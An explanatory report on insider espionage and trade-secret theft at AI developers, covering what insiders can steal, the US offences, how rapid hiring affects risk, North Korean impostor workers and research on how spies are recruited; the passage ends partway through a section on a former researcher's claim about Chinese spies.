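# Insider espionage and trade-secret theft at AI developers: why the threat grows as firms hire quickly

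## What an AI developer has to lose, and who counts as an insider

Insider espionage at AI developers is the theft of secrets by people who have been given access to them by companies that train advanced general-purpose AI models, such as OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and xAI. *Insider threats are AI developers next hurdle* (Axios, March 2024) described it as a new problem for firms hiring quickly to keep up with demand. Foreign spies might pose as employees, and authoritarian governments might pressure their nationals at such firms into spying. Some experts thought AI developers could become bigger targets than chip manufacturers and biotechnology companies. John Carlin, a lawyer and former Justice Department official who had advised smaller firms, said that some of them "just haven't thought about it at all".

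The largest AI developers now think a good deal about insider espionage. Anthropic hired nine people for counterintelligence work in 2024, 14 in 2025 and 33 in 2026 up to mid-November, according to *The hottest job in AI right now may be counterintelligence* (Ma, 2026). The whole company was also growing fast, so the rise does not by itself mean that security takes up a larger share of its staff. The Straits Times reported in *Help wanted* that most counterintelligence salaries at leading AI firms run from $200,000 to about $500,000. The firms compete for a small pool of former intelligence officers.

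### What there is to steal

Training a model produces its weights, a very long list of numbers that determine how the model behaves. Anyone who has the weight files and suitable computers can run the model. The research institute RAND calls the weights the "crown jewels" of an AI organisation, because they are the product of large investments in data, algorithms and computing power, and because an attacker who has them can abuse them almost without restraint. A developer can watch for misuse and close accounts only while the model runs on machines that the developer controls or supervises. A thief can run a stolen copy unobserved and retrain it to stop refusing requests. The theft does not give the thief the ability to make the next model, so the copy loses value as the developer develops newer models.

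That ability lies in algorithmic secrets, meaning unpublished knowledge of how to train or run models better or more cheaply. This knowledge is spread across source code, research notes, records of failed experiments, chat messages and researchers' memories. A thief with computers and competent staff could use it to build models and skip years of trial and error. It is also harder to lock away than a set of weight files, because researchers need it to do their work. Former OpenAI staff told Reuters, in a story The Indian Express ran as *OpenAI employees warned about operational security lapses for years*, that anybody with access to the company's code could see the technical details of many projects, including sensitive ones unrelated to that person's job. The size of the code may once have deterred a thief, but AI agents can now search it. OpenAI replied that it keeps much of its most sensitive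 work in separate repositories with strict access controls, and that the shared repository does not contain the weights. In 2023 an outsider broke in and took details about GPT-4, then the company's leading model. OpenAI said that the hacker had reached only Slack channels open to the whole company, which suggests that the intruder's access was limited but also that any employee could have read those details.

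Chip and data-centre designs, which consist of specifications, design documents and control software, are closer to traditional industrial secrets. The best public inventory comes from the prosecution of Linwei Ding, a former Google engineer whose convictions for trade-secret theft stand, although a judge overturned the espionage counts. According to the Justice Department's *Former Google Engineer Found Guilty of Economic Espionage*, the stolen pages described Google's custom AI chips, its systems built on graphics processors, a network card for fast communication within its supercomputers, and the software that makes thousands of chips work as one machine. Someone with such documents can try to build a comparable cluster, or can persuade investors to pay for one, but still has to buy or manufacture the hardware.

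Training data is the material a model learns from. Much of the raw text and imagery is public, so the secret part is mostly what the developer has added: how it selected and cleaned the data, the proportions in which it mixed sources, and the examples and ratings it paid people to produce. A complete dataset can be very large, but the recipe for assembling it may fit in a short document. A rival could use either to save money and time. An insider who can change the data could also corrupt a future model, though that would be sabotage rather than theft.

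Some of an AI developer's secrets, such as its business plans and government contacts, may not involve technology. In October 2026 federal agents arrested Abdulrahman Alfozan, an OpenAI engineer, on a charge of trying to record conversations with a device hidden behind a television in an executive conference room. According to the complaint, summarised in the Justice Department's *Saudi National Arrested for Installing Surreptitious Audio Recording Device at OpenAI* (2026), meetings in that room often dealt with proprietary research, product plans, business development and the company's dealings with governments. A later court filing alleges that Alfozan also used an internal AI tool to find out which OpenAI officials were likely to meet Saudi ministers. A competitor could use such information to time a product launch or undercut a bid, and a government could learn what a company would accept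 before negotiating with it. OpenAI reported no sign that the engineer improperly accessed or removed weights, source code or customer data, according to a statement reproduced in Daily Pakistan's *Saudi Engineer faces up to 5 Years in Jail* (2026). Alfozan pleaded not guilty on 6 November and was out on bond later that month (Combs, 2026, *Saudi man suspected of spying on OpenAI released on bond*).

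### Insiders and the three routes

An insider is anyone with authorised access to a firm's premises, systems or information, which includes contractors and cleaners as well as research staff. OpenAI tells employees to wipe their whiteboards in case someone has compromised the kitchen or cleaning staff, according to Wall Street Journal reporting in Mint's *AI companies play cat-and-mouse with secret-stealing spies*. A person who goes beyond the access the firm has granted is still an insider. According to the complaint against Alfozan, the engineer had no authority to enter the conference room or join its meetings, but getting into such a room is much easier for someone with a badge and a plausible reason to be in the building. The hacker who took the GPT-4 details in 2023 was an outsider, despite reading much the same messages as an employee could.

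Insiders who steal secrets fall into three groups. A planted employee takes the job in order to spy, under a real or false identity. A coerced employee takes the job in good faith, but a state later pressures them into giving up information, for instance through relatives at home. This group also includes employees whom a state recruits with money or flattery after they are hired. A self-directed thief steals for personal gain, for a start-up or for a new employer, and nobody has sent or pressured them.

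The act of copying a file may reveal little about why an employee took it or for whom. Suppose an engineer at an AI developer copies a 40-page document on training methods to a private storage account one evening. An intelligence service may have picked the engineer out at university, paid for the degree and suggested where to apply. The engineer may instead have joined in good faith, worked there happily for three years, and last month taken a call from an official who asked after the engineer's parents by name. Or the engineer may have agreed to start a company with two friends and want a head start. The access log would show the same account, file and hour in all three cases.

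These differences affect how well screening works. A background check before hiring has some chance of exposing a planted employee, but almost none of exposing pressure that begins three years later or an ambition the engineer has not yet formed. The same reasoning supports Aviv Nahum's criticism, in Mint, of firms that verify a person's identity once and then trust whatever that person does. Nahum has a commercial interest in making this criticism because his company sells software for detecting insider risk.

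A real case can also fit more than one route. Prosecutors told the court that Alfozan may have wanted to improve his own business prospects, to help a foreign government, "or both", according to The Straits Times' *US judge orders Saudi engineer held in OpenAI case*. They allege that a member of the Saudi royal family tried several times to recruit the engineer for an AI venture in Saudi Arabia. If true, this could have been a state's approach to a useful employee, an ordinary job offer, or something in between. The complaint does not allege spying.

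### The two offences

US federal law has two main offences for this conduct, both dating from 1996: theft of trade secrets (section 1832 of title 18 of the federal code) and economic espionage (section 1831). Both require a trade secret, which is information that is valuable because it is not generally known and that its owner takes reasonable steps to keep secret. *23.16 Trade Secret—Defined*, from the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court whose territory includes California, explains that prosecutors must prove the owner took reasonable measures to guard the information. They need not prove that nobody ever disclosed it. A developer that leaves its research notes open to thousands of employees therefore risks a leak and may also allow the defence to argue that it did not take reasonable measures.

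Both sections forbid nearly the same acts, including stealing a secret, copying, downloading or sending one without authorisation, and receiving one knowing it was stolen. They also cover attempts and conspiracies. For those charges, prosecutors do not have to prove that the information was a trade secret, only that the defendant reasonably believed it was, according to the Ninth Circuit's model jury instruction, *8.141A Economic Espionage*. The two offences differ in the thief's purpose and the penalty. The table follows the statutory text in the U.S. Code's *Economic espionage* and the section after it, except for the individual fine for theft, which comes from the Congressional Research Service's *Stealing Trade Secrets and Economic Espionage* (2014).

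| | Theft of trade secrets (section 1832) | Economic espionage (section 1831) |
|---|---|---|
| Benefit | Intent to give an economic benefit to anyone other than the owner | Intent or knowledge that the offence will benefit a foreign government, instrumentality or agent |
| Harm to the owner | The thief must intend it or know of it | Not an element |
| Link to commerce | The secret must relate to a product or service in interstate or foreign commerce, or intended for it | Not an element |
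| Maximum prison term per count | 10 years | 15 years |
| Maximum fine for an individual | $250,000 | $5 million |
| Maximum fine for an organisation | $5 million or three times the secret's value to the organisation, whichever is greater | $10 million or three times the secret's value to the organisation, whichever is greater |

Economic espionage therefore also requires proof about a foreign government and about the thief's state of mind. Courts have read this element broadly in some respects. Courthouse News' *Ex-Google employee must face charges of stealing AI secrets* (2025) describes a ruling in which Judge Vince Chhabria held that the benefit need not be economic and can be reputational, strategic or tactical. The thief need not have delivered anything, and no government has to have ordered the theft. Chhabria based the second conclusion on the text of the statute, and the Second Circuit,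 a federal appeals court in New York, had already reached it in *U.S. v. Zheng* (2024). Not everyone has found this point equally clear, since the commentary to the Ninth Circuit's jury instruction still recommends giving that instruction in cases with evidence of government-sponsored activity.

The defendant's state of mind is harder to prove. Mint's *500 secret AI files and a China startup* reports that Chhabria overturned the espionage verdicts against Ding in August 2026 because the evidence did not show that the engineer knew or intended, when copying the files, that the Chinese government would benefit. Ding was sentenced to just under a year on the remaining theft counts, far below the maximum.

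The two offences do not correspond exactly to the three routes. A planted employee who works for a foreign service is the clearest case of economic espionage. A coerced employee may fall under the same section, because knowing that a foreign government will benefit is enough even if the employee acts unwillingly, though a court might accept a defence of duress. A self-directed thief ordinarily commits only theft of trade secrets, but if he knows that the buyer is a foreign ministry, he commits economic espionage, the graver offence, even though nobody sent or pressured him.

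### Who benefits, and why the count is too low

Officials most often name governments as the beneficiaries, chiefly China and, more recently, Saudi Arabia. Firms that a state owns or directs come next. Section 1831 treats these firms like the state itself, because its definition of "foreign instrumentality" includes any company that a foreign government substantially owns, controls or sponsors. A private start-up that hopes for government funding or government customers is harder to classify.

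Ordinary rivals get less attention, and probably less than they deserve. OpenAI and Apple have been in civil litigation over allegations that poached employees took confidential files to their new jobs, and xAI has made a similar allegation in a civil suit against an engineer who left for OpenAI. An older dispute between two manufacturers shows what a competitor can gain. In *Comet Technologies USA, Inc. v. XP Power, LLC* (2026), the Ninth Circuit recounted how engineers with thousands of stolen files produced complete designs and a development plan for their new employer's product lines in nine days. The court nonetheless ordered a new trial because of a problem with the jury instructions.

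Nobody knows how many such thefts occur, partly because copying files is often a normal part of an insider's job. Brandon Pugh, of the R Street Institute think tank, told Axios that short of constant cameras or checks at the door "that stuff is hard to catch". Randy Watt, a security consultant, estimates that for every person caught there are half a dozen others. Watt sells threat assessments and his estimate is a guess with no data behind it, but there are surely more thieves than are caught.

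Companies may also keep quiet about the thefts they do discover, because publicity can alarm investors and customers, and a quiet dismissal is cheaper than a trial. MIT Technology Review's *Two former Twitter employees have been charged with spying for Saudi Arabia* (2019) described the case as unlikely to be isolated, but added that Silicon Valley's secrecy made it hard to be sure. One of the two had left the United States before prosecutors could charge him, so even a publicly known case may never produce a verdict.

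The record of prosecutions is even less complete. In July 2026 the Justice Department dropped a 15-year-old economic espionage case against Pangang, a Chinese state-owned group. *DOJ Ends 15-Year-Old Economic Espionage Case*, by the law firm Sidley, observes that criminal court is often the hardest place to get a result, and that companies and governments can turn to civil suits or trade measures instead. Prosecutors may also choose a different criminal charge. Alfozan faces up to five years under a law against intercepting conversations, so a search for trade-secret prosecutions would miss the best-known insider case at an AI developer in 2026. A count of arrests, on the other hand, may be too high, because it includes people whom a court may later clear.

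## How rapid hiring raises the risk

Rapid hiring gives a company more employees and a larger share of new ones, and these two changes affect the risk of theft differently. Each additional employee with access is another person who might steal. A larger share of newcomers adds to the risk only if newcomers are more likely to steal than established staff, or if absorbing them weakens the company's controls. This matters in practice because a company that stops hiring will have an experienced workforce within a few years, but still a large one.

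### What size does on its own

Suppose that each employee has the same probability p of stealing secrets in a given year, and that each acts independently. The probability that one employee does not steal is 1 − p, and the probability that none of N employees steals is (1 − p)^N. The probability of at least one thief is therefore:

P(at least one) = 1 − (1 − p)^N

If each employee has a 1 in 5,000 chance of stealing secrets in a given year, a firm with 1,000 staff has an 18% chance of at least one thief that year, and a firm with 5,000 staff has a 63% chance. The 1 in 5,000 rate is invented for illustration. Nobody knows the true rate, and the results depend heavily on it. At 1 in 50,000, the chances fall to 2% for the smaller firm and just under 10% for the larger one. At 1 in 500, the smaller firm's chance is 86% and the larger firm is almost certain to have a thief.

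For very large employers, the expected number of thieves, N multiplied by p, is a better guide than the chance of having at least one. A firm with 100,000 staff and a p of 1 in 5,000 should expect 20 thieves a year. If it hires another 50,000 people, the expected number rises to 30, but the chance of having at least one barely changes because it is already close to 100%.

N should count everyone who can reach a given secret, including contractors with access and excluding employees without it. The formula also assumes that the decisions are independent, which they may not be, since a planted employee could recommend an accomplice for a job. And p probably rises with the value of the secrets. Phil Venables, a former chief information security officer for Google Cloud, told the Wall Street Journal, in a story that Mint carried, that AI companies are bigger targets because so much value is concentrated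 in a handful of them. Venables invests in a firm that sells insider-risk software, but his point is hard to dispute. If an AI developer's secrets gain value while it hires, both p and N rise.

### How fast the developers have grown

OpenAI and Anthropic were both small companies at the start of 2023.

| Date | OpenAI | Anthropic |
|---|---|---|
| Early 2023 | 375 (February) | 85 (start of the year) |
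| Late 2023 | 770 | 300 |
| 31 December 2024 | | about 940 |
| March 2026 | about 4,500 | |
| 30 September 2026 | | about 5,300 |
| End of 2026 | about 8,000 (planned) | |

The 2023 counts come from Pasricha's *The Hiring Boom at AI Companies*. Financial Express' *Anthropic IPO* took the later Anthropic figures from the prospectus the company filed for its stock-market listing, so they are the most reliable in the table. OpenAI's 2026 figures are less certain because Tetley (2026) repeated them from the Financial Times, which relied on two unnamed people with direct knowledge, and because the 8,000 is a target rather than a count. Dated figures for xAI are harder to find.

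OpenAI's staff grew twelvefold in about three years, and Anthropic's more than sixtyfold in under four. If each employee had a 1 in 5,000 chance of stealing secrets in a given year (an invented figure), headcount growth alone would have raised Anthropic's chance of having at least one thief in a year from under 2% at the start of 2023 to about 65% in September 2026.

### How new the staff are

The share of staff who joined within the past year depends on the growth rate, g, and on attrition, a, the proportion of the original staff who leave. Count the starting staff as 1. By the end of the year the firm has 1 + g people, and it has had to hire g + a of them, enough to supply the growth and replace the leavers. The newcomers' share is:

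(g + a)/(1 + g)

If a firm of 100 loses ten people in a year, and nobody both joins and leaves within that year, it has to hire 110 people to double in size. Those new hires make up 55% of its 200 staff. To grow by 10% instead, it has to hire 20 people, who make up 18% of its 110 staff.

Anthropic has been growing faster than a firm that doubles its staff every year. At least 82% of its staff in September 2026 had joined since the end of 2024. At a steady pace, that is growth of about 170% a year. If 10% of staff left each year, roughly two-thirds of those remaining would have been there for less than a year. If OpenAI meets its headcount target, at least 44% of its staff at the end of 2026 will have joined since March.

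How much this matters depends on how risky newcomers are. If a newcomer is twice as likely to steal as an established colleague, the average risk per employee is 1.55 times the rate for established staff in the firm that doubles and 1.18 times in the firm that grows by 10%. Rapid growth therefore raises the risk per head by about 31%. Doubling the number of staff, by itself, raises the expected number of thieves by 100%. The larger share of newcomers would have as great an effect only if they were more than six times as likely to steal as established colleagues.

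New hires may be less likely to steal than established staff. They know less about where the valuable material is, and have had less time to develop a grievance or attract a foreign service's attention. If they are half as likely to steal, rapid growth lowers the risk per head by about a fifth. Planted employees raise the risk, because they arrive already intending to steal. Which effect is larger is an empirical question, and the experts who warn about fast hiring do not quantify it.

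### What speed strains

Much of the worry about rapid hiring is that controls work less well in a fast-growing firm than in a slow-growing one. The calculation above assumes they work equally well in both.

Checks on new employees take time. Business Chief's *Inside OpenAI's Plans to Keep Pace with Competitors* gives the Financial Times' estimate that OpenAI would have to hire about 12 people a day to reach 8,000. That works out as a calendar-day figure, and the number per working day is closer to 17, not counting replacements for people who leave. Suppose five people on a security team spend a total of 200 hours a week checking recruits. At 20 recruits a week, each gets ten hours. At 84 a week, or 12 a day, each gets less than two and a half, and shorter checks mostly help planted employees. The company can hire more checkers, but they need training too, and a candidate who has to wait for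 clearance may accept a rival's offer.

Anthropic warned investors that rapid growth had put pressure on its management and that it expected the pressure to continue, according to Financial Express. It also warned of people seeking jobs under false identities to reach its proprietary information, and of outsiders pressing employees to share data, according to CBS News' *Anthropic's IPO filing lists 93 pages of risks*. The warnings about false identities and outside pressure are not evidence that either has happened. Companies going public commonly list many risks, the finance professor Jay Ritter told CBS News.

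Managers are also less likely to know the people who work for them. A manager has to learn what is normal for someone before noticing a change, such as working odd hours or asking about other teams' projects. If newcomers are spread evenly through the ranks, both the manager and the subordinate have been there for more than a year in about 20% of pairs at the firm where 55% of staff are new, and about 67% at the firm where 18% are new. Reorganisations, which are frequent in fast-growing firms, would lower both numbers. A company that promotes from within has managers who know the company, though many of them will be managing for the first time.

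Aviv Nahum asked in Mint whether AI companies' ability to manage insider risk is growing as fast as their workforces. Anthropic hired nine counterintelligence staff in 2024, or one for every 104 employees it had at the end of that year. By mid-November 2026 it had hired 56 since the start of 2024, or about one for every 95 employees it had in September. This rough comparison doesn't account for counterintelligence staff who joined before 2024 or have since left, but it suggests that the number of specialists has kept pace with Anthropic's growth. It doesn't show whether one specialist for every hundred or so employees is enough.

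AI developers compete for the same researchers, so a firm that hires quickly often takes employees from its rivals. These employees bring what they know and occasionally, according to their former employers' lawsuits, files as well. Across the industry, a hiring boom therefore increases the number of people who leave a firm knowing its secrets, even at firms that are not growing.

### Access rules from a smaller company

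A start-up with 50 employees can reasonably let everyone read everything, because people know each other, work on several projects at once, and would waste time asking for permission. If the company keeps that rule as it grows, its exposure to theft increases faster than its headcount.

Suppose 1,000 employees have each produced ten documents worth stealing, and everyone can read all of them. Each pairing of an employee with a document is an opportunity for theft, so 1,000 employees and 10,000 documents create 10 million opportunities. If the staff doubles and the new employees are as productive as their colleagues, 2,000 employees and 20,000 documents create 40 million opportunities, four times as many. If each employee could read only the documents of their own team of 50, doubling the staff would raise the number from 500,000 to 1 million.

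Under fully open access, a company that grew as Anthropic did between the end of 2024 and September 2026 would have about 32 times as many pairs. That figure assumes a constant amount of material per employee, but at Anthropic the amount has risen sharply. In the third quarter of 2026 its average engineer contributed 45 times as much code per day as in 2024, according to Mint's *Anthropic’s IPO prospectus by the head-spinning numbers*, and in September the company's own models wrote 90% of the contributions. Most of that code is presumably routine and of little use to a thief.

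The number of pairs also overstates the damage because a thief who already has the best training recipe gains little from the ten-thousandth document. Losses will therefore grow more slowly than the square of the headcount.

OpenAI is the best-documented example of a company that kept the open access of a small firm after it had grown. Reuters reported in November 2026, drawing on five people familiar with the company's practices, that anyone with access to the code in its shared store, or "monorepo", could see unrelated projects. OpenAI also kept much of its research documentation on GitHub, a code-hosting service, and on the messaging service Slack, where some employees feared a determined person could still find crucial information. Three people said the company had not regularly reviewed the security of its internal tools, including the isolated environments in which researchers stress-test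 new models. Employees often modified those tools for their own work, and nobody consistently tested the changes for security problems.

Some employees had been warning about this risk since before ChatGPT launched in late 2022. They took their concerns to senior executives and the board, and some came away believing management cared more about keeping up with Google and Anthropic than about security. One researcher wrote a memo in 2023 about the danger of Chinese infiltration.

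OpenAI disputes the claim that it does not take security seriously. Its spokesperson, Elana Widmann, told Reuters that the company is one of the most targeted organisations in the world and invests heavily in protection against insiders, criminals and states. OpenAI says it keeps the weights and much of its most sensitive work out of the shared store, and now reviews its internal tools regularly. City AM had reported that in 2025 staff on some sensitive projects could discuss them only with colleagues whom the company had formally admitted to the project.

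The reply does not contradict the former employees' main point, that a great deal of technical information was open to people who did not need it, but it limits what follows from that. If only a small group can reach the weights, then N for the weights is the size of that group, and hiring another thousand salespeople does not change it. N still grows with total headcount for whatever remains widely accessible, which at OpenAI seems to have been mostly code and research notes. Those are also likely to contain algorithmic secrets.

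OpenAI's internal openness predates its rapid growth, since employees were already complaining about it when the company had a few hundred staff. But growth made that openness more dangerous. In February 2023, a file that every employee could read had at most 375 readers. By March 2026, a file with the same permissions would have had about 4,500.

Each of those readers also has an account that an outsider can take over. The security firm Hacktron AI said that in July 2026 three of its researchers used an Anthropic model to break into the ChatGPT accounts of several OpenAI employees, and from there reached some internal systems, including the shared code store. OpenAI thanked the researchers and said it had taken steps to reduce the risk of similar attacks. Although no insider did anything wrong, broad access exposed the company to the same risk as a dishonest employee would have, because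 whoever controls an account can read what its owner can read.

### Lax habits across the industry

OpenAI was not unusual, if the consultancy Gladstone AI is right. Gladstone, which advises US federal agencies, interviewed insiders from OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Anthropic and other developers for an investigation it coordinated with the State Department. Its founders, Jeremie and Edouard Harris, told The Washington Times (2024) that employees took their laptops to work at a nearby Starbucks, and that some people ran experiments on AI models on laptops without proper supervision. Edouard Harris said that security was "far lower" at smaller developers than at giants such as Google and Microsoft.

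In one anecdote, a security official at an AI developer reportedly told an AI worker that the company was not worried about Chinese theft, because no model resembling its work had appeared in China. This is a poor inference, because a state that had stolen a model might use it privately or use the methods behind it to improve a model that looked different. In either case, it would have no reason to publish the result on a leaderboard.

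Gladstone's evidence also has weaknesses. To protect its sources, the firm would not say which developer had which problem, so nobody can check whether the fastest-growing companies had the worst habits. The story about the security official is third-hand, from an insider who relayed someone else's conversation. Edouard Harris also claimed that technology developed in the United States "is just being stolen on a routine basis", but the newspaper gave no examples. The State Department said that the assessment did not necessarily represent the government's views and was one of many sources it might consult. Google DeepMind replied that it takes security seriously, while OpenAI and Anthropic did not respond to the newspaper.

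The findings credibly describe habits but are weaker evidence of theft. They also suggest that growth can help. A small firm has fewer potential thieves, but if Gladstone is right about smaller developers, each of them faces weaker controls. A growing firm can afford a security department, which may lower the risk per employee even as the number of employees rises. Whether the total risk rises or falls then depends on how soon the company builds the department.

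### How well the record fits

The best-known conviction does not fit the idea that rapid hiring is to blame. Linwei Ding joined Google in 2019 and, according to prosecutors, began copying files in 2022, though an early report in Axios gave 2021. On either date he was an established employee of a mature company that, as Axios noted, had invested in counter-espionage for years. One would expect such a case at any very large employer, which will have some thieves on its staff however carefully and slowly it hires. The pending charge against Abdulrahman Alfozan, an engineer, concerns a company that was growing fast, but prosecutors do not blame hurried hiring in their public account, and he denies the charge.

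One conviction is not enough to establish whether rapid hiring raises the risk of theft, and known cases are a biased sample because companies with experienced security teams catch a larger share of their thieves. If rapid growth weakens detection, the firms with the worst problem will report the fewest cases, and a list of convictions will make mature firms look worse than they are.

Competition is a rival explanation for the disorder at young developers. Pressure to beat other firms makes a company both hire quickly and postpone security work, so the two would appear together even if neither caused the other. Will DePue, a researcher who left OpenAI in April 2026, wrote that AI leaders "can't sacrifice velocity for security", according to NDTV. John Carlin made a similar point to Axios about start-ups whose investors want them to launch products quickly. Joshua Saxe, of the security company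 Abundant Security, gave both explanations in DT Next's *OpenAI Ignored Employees Who Warned It Wasn’t Doing Enough About Security*, a New York Times story from September 2026. Saxe thought OpenAI's security was about what one would expect from a laboratory that had grown at a "blistering pace" and had concentrated on beating competitors. OpenAI replied that it was committed to safety but recognised "a need to move faster" on its security practices.

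If competition is the main cause, slower hiring alone would achieve little, because a company in a hurry would still leave its files open to its existing staff. A company could also hire quickly and stay reasonably secure if its leaders accepted the delays from extra checks and narrower access.

Growth might also discourage some theft by making employees rich. According to estimates in The Observer, repeated by Financial Express, Anthropic's stock-market listing could make more than 4,000 of its roughly 5,300 employees millionaires. Someone with that much to lose has less reason to sell a secret. The deterrent is probably weakest for recent recruits, who tend to hold fewer shares, and it offers little protection when a state threatens an employee's family.

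For now, the claim that rapid hiring raises the risk beyond the effect of having more employees rests on reasoning and expert opinion. Axios's experts, Nahum and Saxe cite no data comparing insider incidents with company growth or length of service. A useful study would compare thefts per employee per year across firms with similar secrets, separating newcomers from established staff and fast-growing firms from slow ones. It would also have to record how long each theft went unnoticed, because a firm that doubled in size last year may have had thefts that it will not discover until the year after next.

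## Spies who apply for jobs

Planted employees have to get through a company's hiring process before they can steal anything, so hurried hiring helps them more than any other kind of thief. Some apply under a false identity, with a stolen or invented name, documents and work history. Others apply as themselves, with a real degree and former colleagues who remember them, and hide only that they work for a foreign intelligence service. A check that exposes a false identity may be useless against this second group.

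| Check | Applicant with a false identity | Real person with a hidden loyalty |
|---|---|---|
| Examining identity documents | Can expose a forged or stolen identity | No use, because the documents are genuine |
| Meeting the applicant in person | Strong, if the company compares the person with the documents and the earlier video interview | No use |
| Calling former employers on independently found numbers | Strong | Weak, because they will confirm the history |
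| Technical interview | Weak, because an impostor may have the skills or get help | No use |
| Investigating finances, travel and foreign contacts | Can reveal gaps in an invented life | The best available check, though a careful spy may leave nothing to find |
| Watching a new account closely for the first weeks | Good against careless impostors | Weak against someone prepared to wait |

Governments investigate finances, travel and contacts before they grant a security clearance. A company can buy a search of criminal and employment records, but it cannot compel a foreign bank or police force to answer its questions.

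### North Korea's remote workers

The best-documented impostors are North Korean computer specialists who take remote jobs at foreign companies and send most of their wages home to a government under sanctions. They apply under stolen or invented identities. An intermediary in the United States receives the company's laptop and keeps it running at home, so the worker can control it from abroad while appearing to be in the country.

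In July 2025 a federal judge sentenced Christina Chapman, an Arizona intermediary who had pleaded guilty, to eight and a half years in prison. According to the Justice Department, the scheme used the stolen identities of 68 Americans, reached 309 US companies and brought in more than $17 million. That is about $55,000 per company, which looks more like wages than the price of trade secrets. In a December 2024 indictment of 14 North Koreans, prosecutors allege a larger operation that earned at least $88 million over about six years. They also allege that some of its workers stole information from their employers and threatened to publish it unless the employers paid.

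Steve Povolny, a vice-president at the security firm Exabeam, described in TechRadar's *A candidate who was hostile from day one never produces that baseline* how his company hired an applicant linked to North Korea. The applicant did well in a technical interview and a take-home test, sat a video interview, and passed background and US right-to-work checks. He used a stolen identity, so the background check found a real history. His driving licence was a fake, probably made with AI, and reviewers missed that the ears in the photograph were visibly distorted. An outside identity-verification company missed other forged paperwork, and nobody properly checked the references, which were also fake. The hiring team suspected that he was getting live answers from an AI tool during the video interview, but Exabeam hired him anyway.

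Exabeam caught the new hire as soon as he logged in. His username matched one that a threat-intelligence feed linked to North Korean operatives, and his account behaved oddly for a new employee's. Staff isolated and wiped the laptop before he could do real damage. Exabeam sells monitoring software, so it benefits commercially from a story in which hiring checks fail and monitoring works. But the story is also embarrassing for a security firm, which makes the failures easier to believe. The username match was partly luck, because if he had chosen a new username, Exabeam would have had only the account's odd behaviour as evidence.

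Odd behaviour is hard to recognise in a new employee. Programs for detecting dishonest insiders usually compare a person's current behaviour with their behaviour over previous months, and a new employee has no such record. Povolny therefore considers an impostor harder to catch than an established employee whom a foreign service has recruited. He advises watching every new account closely for the first few weeks, which costs little, and making interviews harder to fake. An interviewer can leave a problem vague to see whether the candidate asks questions, or change it halfway through.

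AI has made it easier to create fake job applicants. Anthropic (2025) reported that fraudsters were using AI to create false identities. A skilled forger could always make one convincing passport, as Povolny points out, but the work limited how many applications a forger could support. One person can now run dozens. He predicts that companies will return to in-person interviews for any job with significant access, though he concedes that this would be slow and would shrink the pool of candidates. These drawbacks would be smaller for a company whose staff already work in an office, provided somebody checks that the person who turns up for work is the person who was interviewed.

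### AI developers as targets

In the filing for its stock-market listing, Anthropic told investors that "we have been and expect that we will continue to be targeted" by people seeking jobs under false identities, as Constantin (2026) reported in *AI labs hire from US intelligence to fight state espionage*. CBS News had paraphrased the warning as something bad actors could do, but the filing describes attempts that have already happened. Anthropic probably chose this wording deliberately, because a company that presents a past event as a mere possibility can face claims that it misled investors.

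The sentence still establishes very little, since it would be true even if Anthropic had seen only a handful of crude forgeries. Anthropic does not say there how many impostors applied, which country they came from or whether any of them were hired.

In an indictment made public in June 2025, prosecutors alleged that a participant in a North Korean remote-work scheme had accessed export-controlled data at a Californian defence contractor that develops AI-powered equipment. This is the closest criminal case, although the contractor does not train general-purpose models. There is no comparable public case at OpenAI, Anthropic or their main competitors.

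AI developers pay so well that the salary alone would be reason enough for an impostor to apply. Povolny describes the North Korean programme as largely a way of raising revenue, with intrusion and theft "riding alongside the paycheck", while he says Chinese intelligence services mostly want information. This difference may not protect an employer for long, because a North Korean worker who joined for the wages answers to a government that can also ask for the source code once it learns where he works.

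### How many spies took the job in order to spy

Real people with a hidden loyalty are harder to count. The best figures come from the US Defense Department's Defense Personnel and Security Research Center (PERSEREC), which has collected public information on American spies since the 1980s. In *The Resource Exfiltration Project*, Jaros, Rhyner and colleagues (2019) studied 83 people who had removed material from the department without permission and had pleaded guilty or been convicted by the end of 2017.

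Nine of the 83, or 11%, had sought a particular job or career in order to take material. The researchers found no evidence of such a plan for the other 74. The number of planted employees could be lower than nine, because the category includes people who turned down promotions to keep their access, and they may have joined honestly. It could also be higher, because the researchers relied on public sources and a defendant has little reason to admit to such a plan.

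Interviews with imprisoned spies also suggest that few took their jobs in order to spy. Fischer's *Espionage*, an article from the Defense Department's security institute, describes Project Slammer, in which psychologists and counterintelligence specialists questioned 30 of these prisoners at length. None had entered a position of trust intending to spy. The sample is small, though. If one spy in ten had planned it from the start, a random group of 30 would still include no such person about 4% of the time.

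Most of the 83 people Jaros and colleagues studied therefore seem to have turned after they were hired. At some point 47 of them offered material to an outsider, while outsiders approached 24. Money was the most common motive (40 cases), followed by ideology (25). Five acted under real or perceived blackmail. Trouble at work, such as a demotion or the loss of a clearance, contributed to the decision in 20 cases.

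Foreign intelligence services, however, sometimes recruit people before they get the job. *The Expanding Spectrum of Espionage by Americans* (Herbig, 2017) covers 209 people who had committed espionage-related offences since 1947. Of the 67 who began after 1989, 60% volunteered and 40% were recruited, mostly by a foreign intelligence service. Across the whole period, some of Cuba's recruits became government employees only after they were recruited. Cuban intelligence recruited Kendall Myers, then told him to look for work in the Washington area that would give him access to classified information. He became a State Department analyst, and he and his wife Gwendolyn spied for about 30 years before they were caught and pleaded guilty in 2009.

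Ana Montes went to Cuba for intelligence training in 1985, which included practice lie-detector tests to help her pass a real one. She later became the Defense Intelligence Agency's top official on Cuba, and spied for 17 years before her arrest in 2001. Prosecutors allege that a fellow student, Marta Rita Velazquez, recruited Montes and also spied from a series of government jobs. Velazquez moved to Sweden before they charged her. Myers and Montes both passed the government's vetting without forged papers.

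Planted employees probably make up a larger share of all spies than of convicted spies, because amateurs who walk into an embassy to volunteer are easier to catch. In the earlier PERSEREC study that Fischer summarised, 44% of volunteers were caught before they could pass anything on, compared with 7% of recruits. Planted employees resemble the recruits because a foreign service chooses their target and trains them.

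Jaros and colleagues caution that their findings may not apply to private companies, and there are good reasons to expect a different pattern there. The Defense Department investigates people before clearing them, which should stop or deter some planted employees, so a company with lighter checks could have a higher proportion of them. Herbig's study covers only Americans, while AI developers recruit worldwide. Neither study includes spies who were never caught. The PERSEREC figures are good evidence that many insiders start spying after they are hired, but they cannot show that only one corporate spy in ten is planted.

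### Coxon's estimate

Jacob Coxon, who spent three years as a researcher at OpenAI and then Anthropic, believes China already has spies in both companies. He resigned from Anthropic in September 2026 with a public warning about the dangers of AI. In a podcast interview the following month, he said he was 90% confident in this belief about spies, according to NDTV's *China Already Has Spies At Anthropic And OpenAI*.

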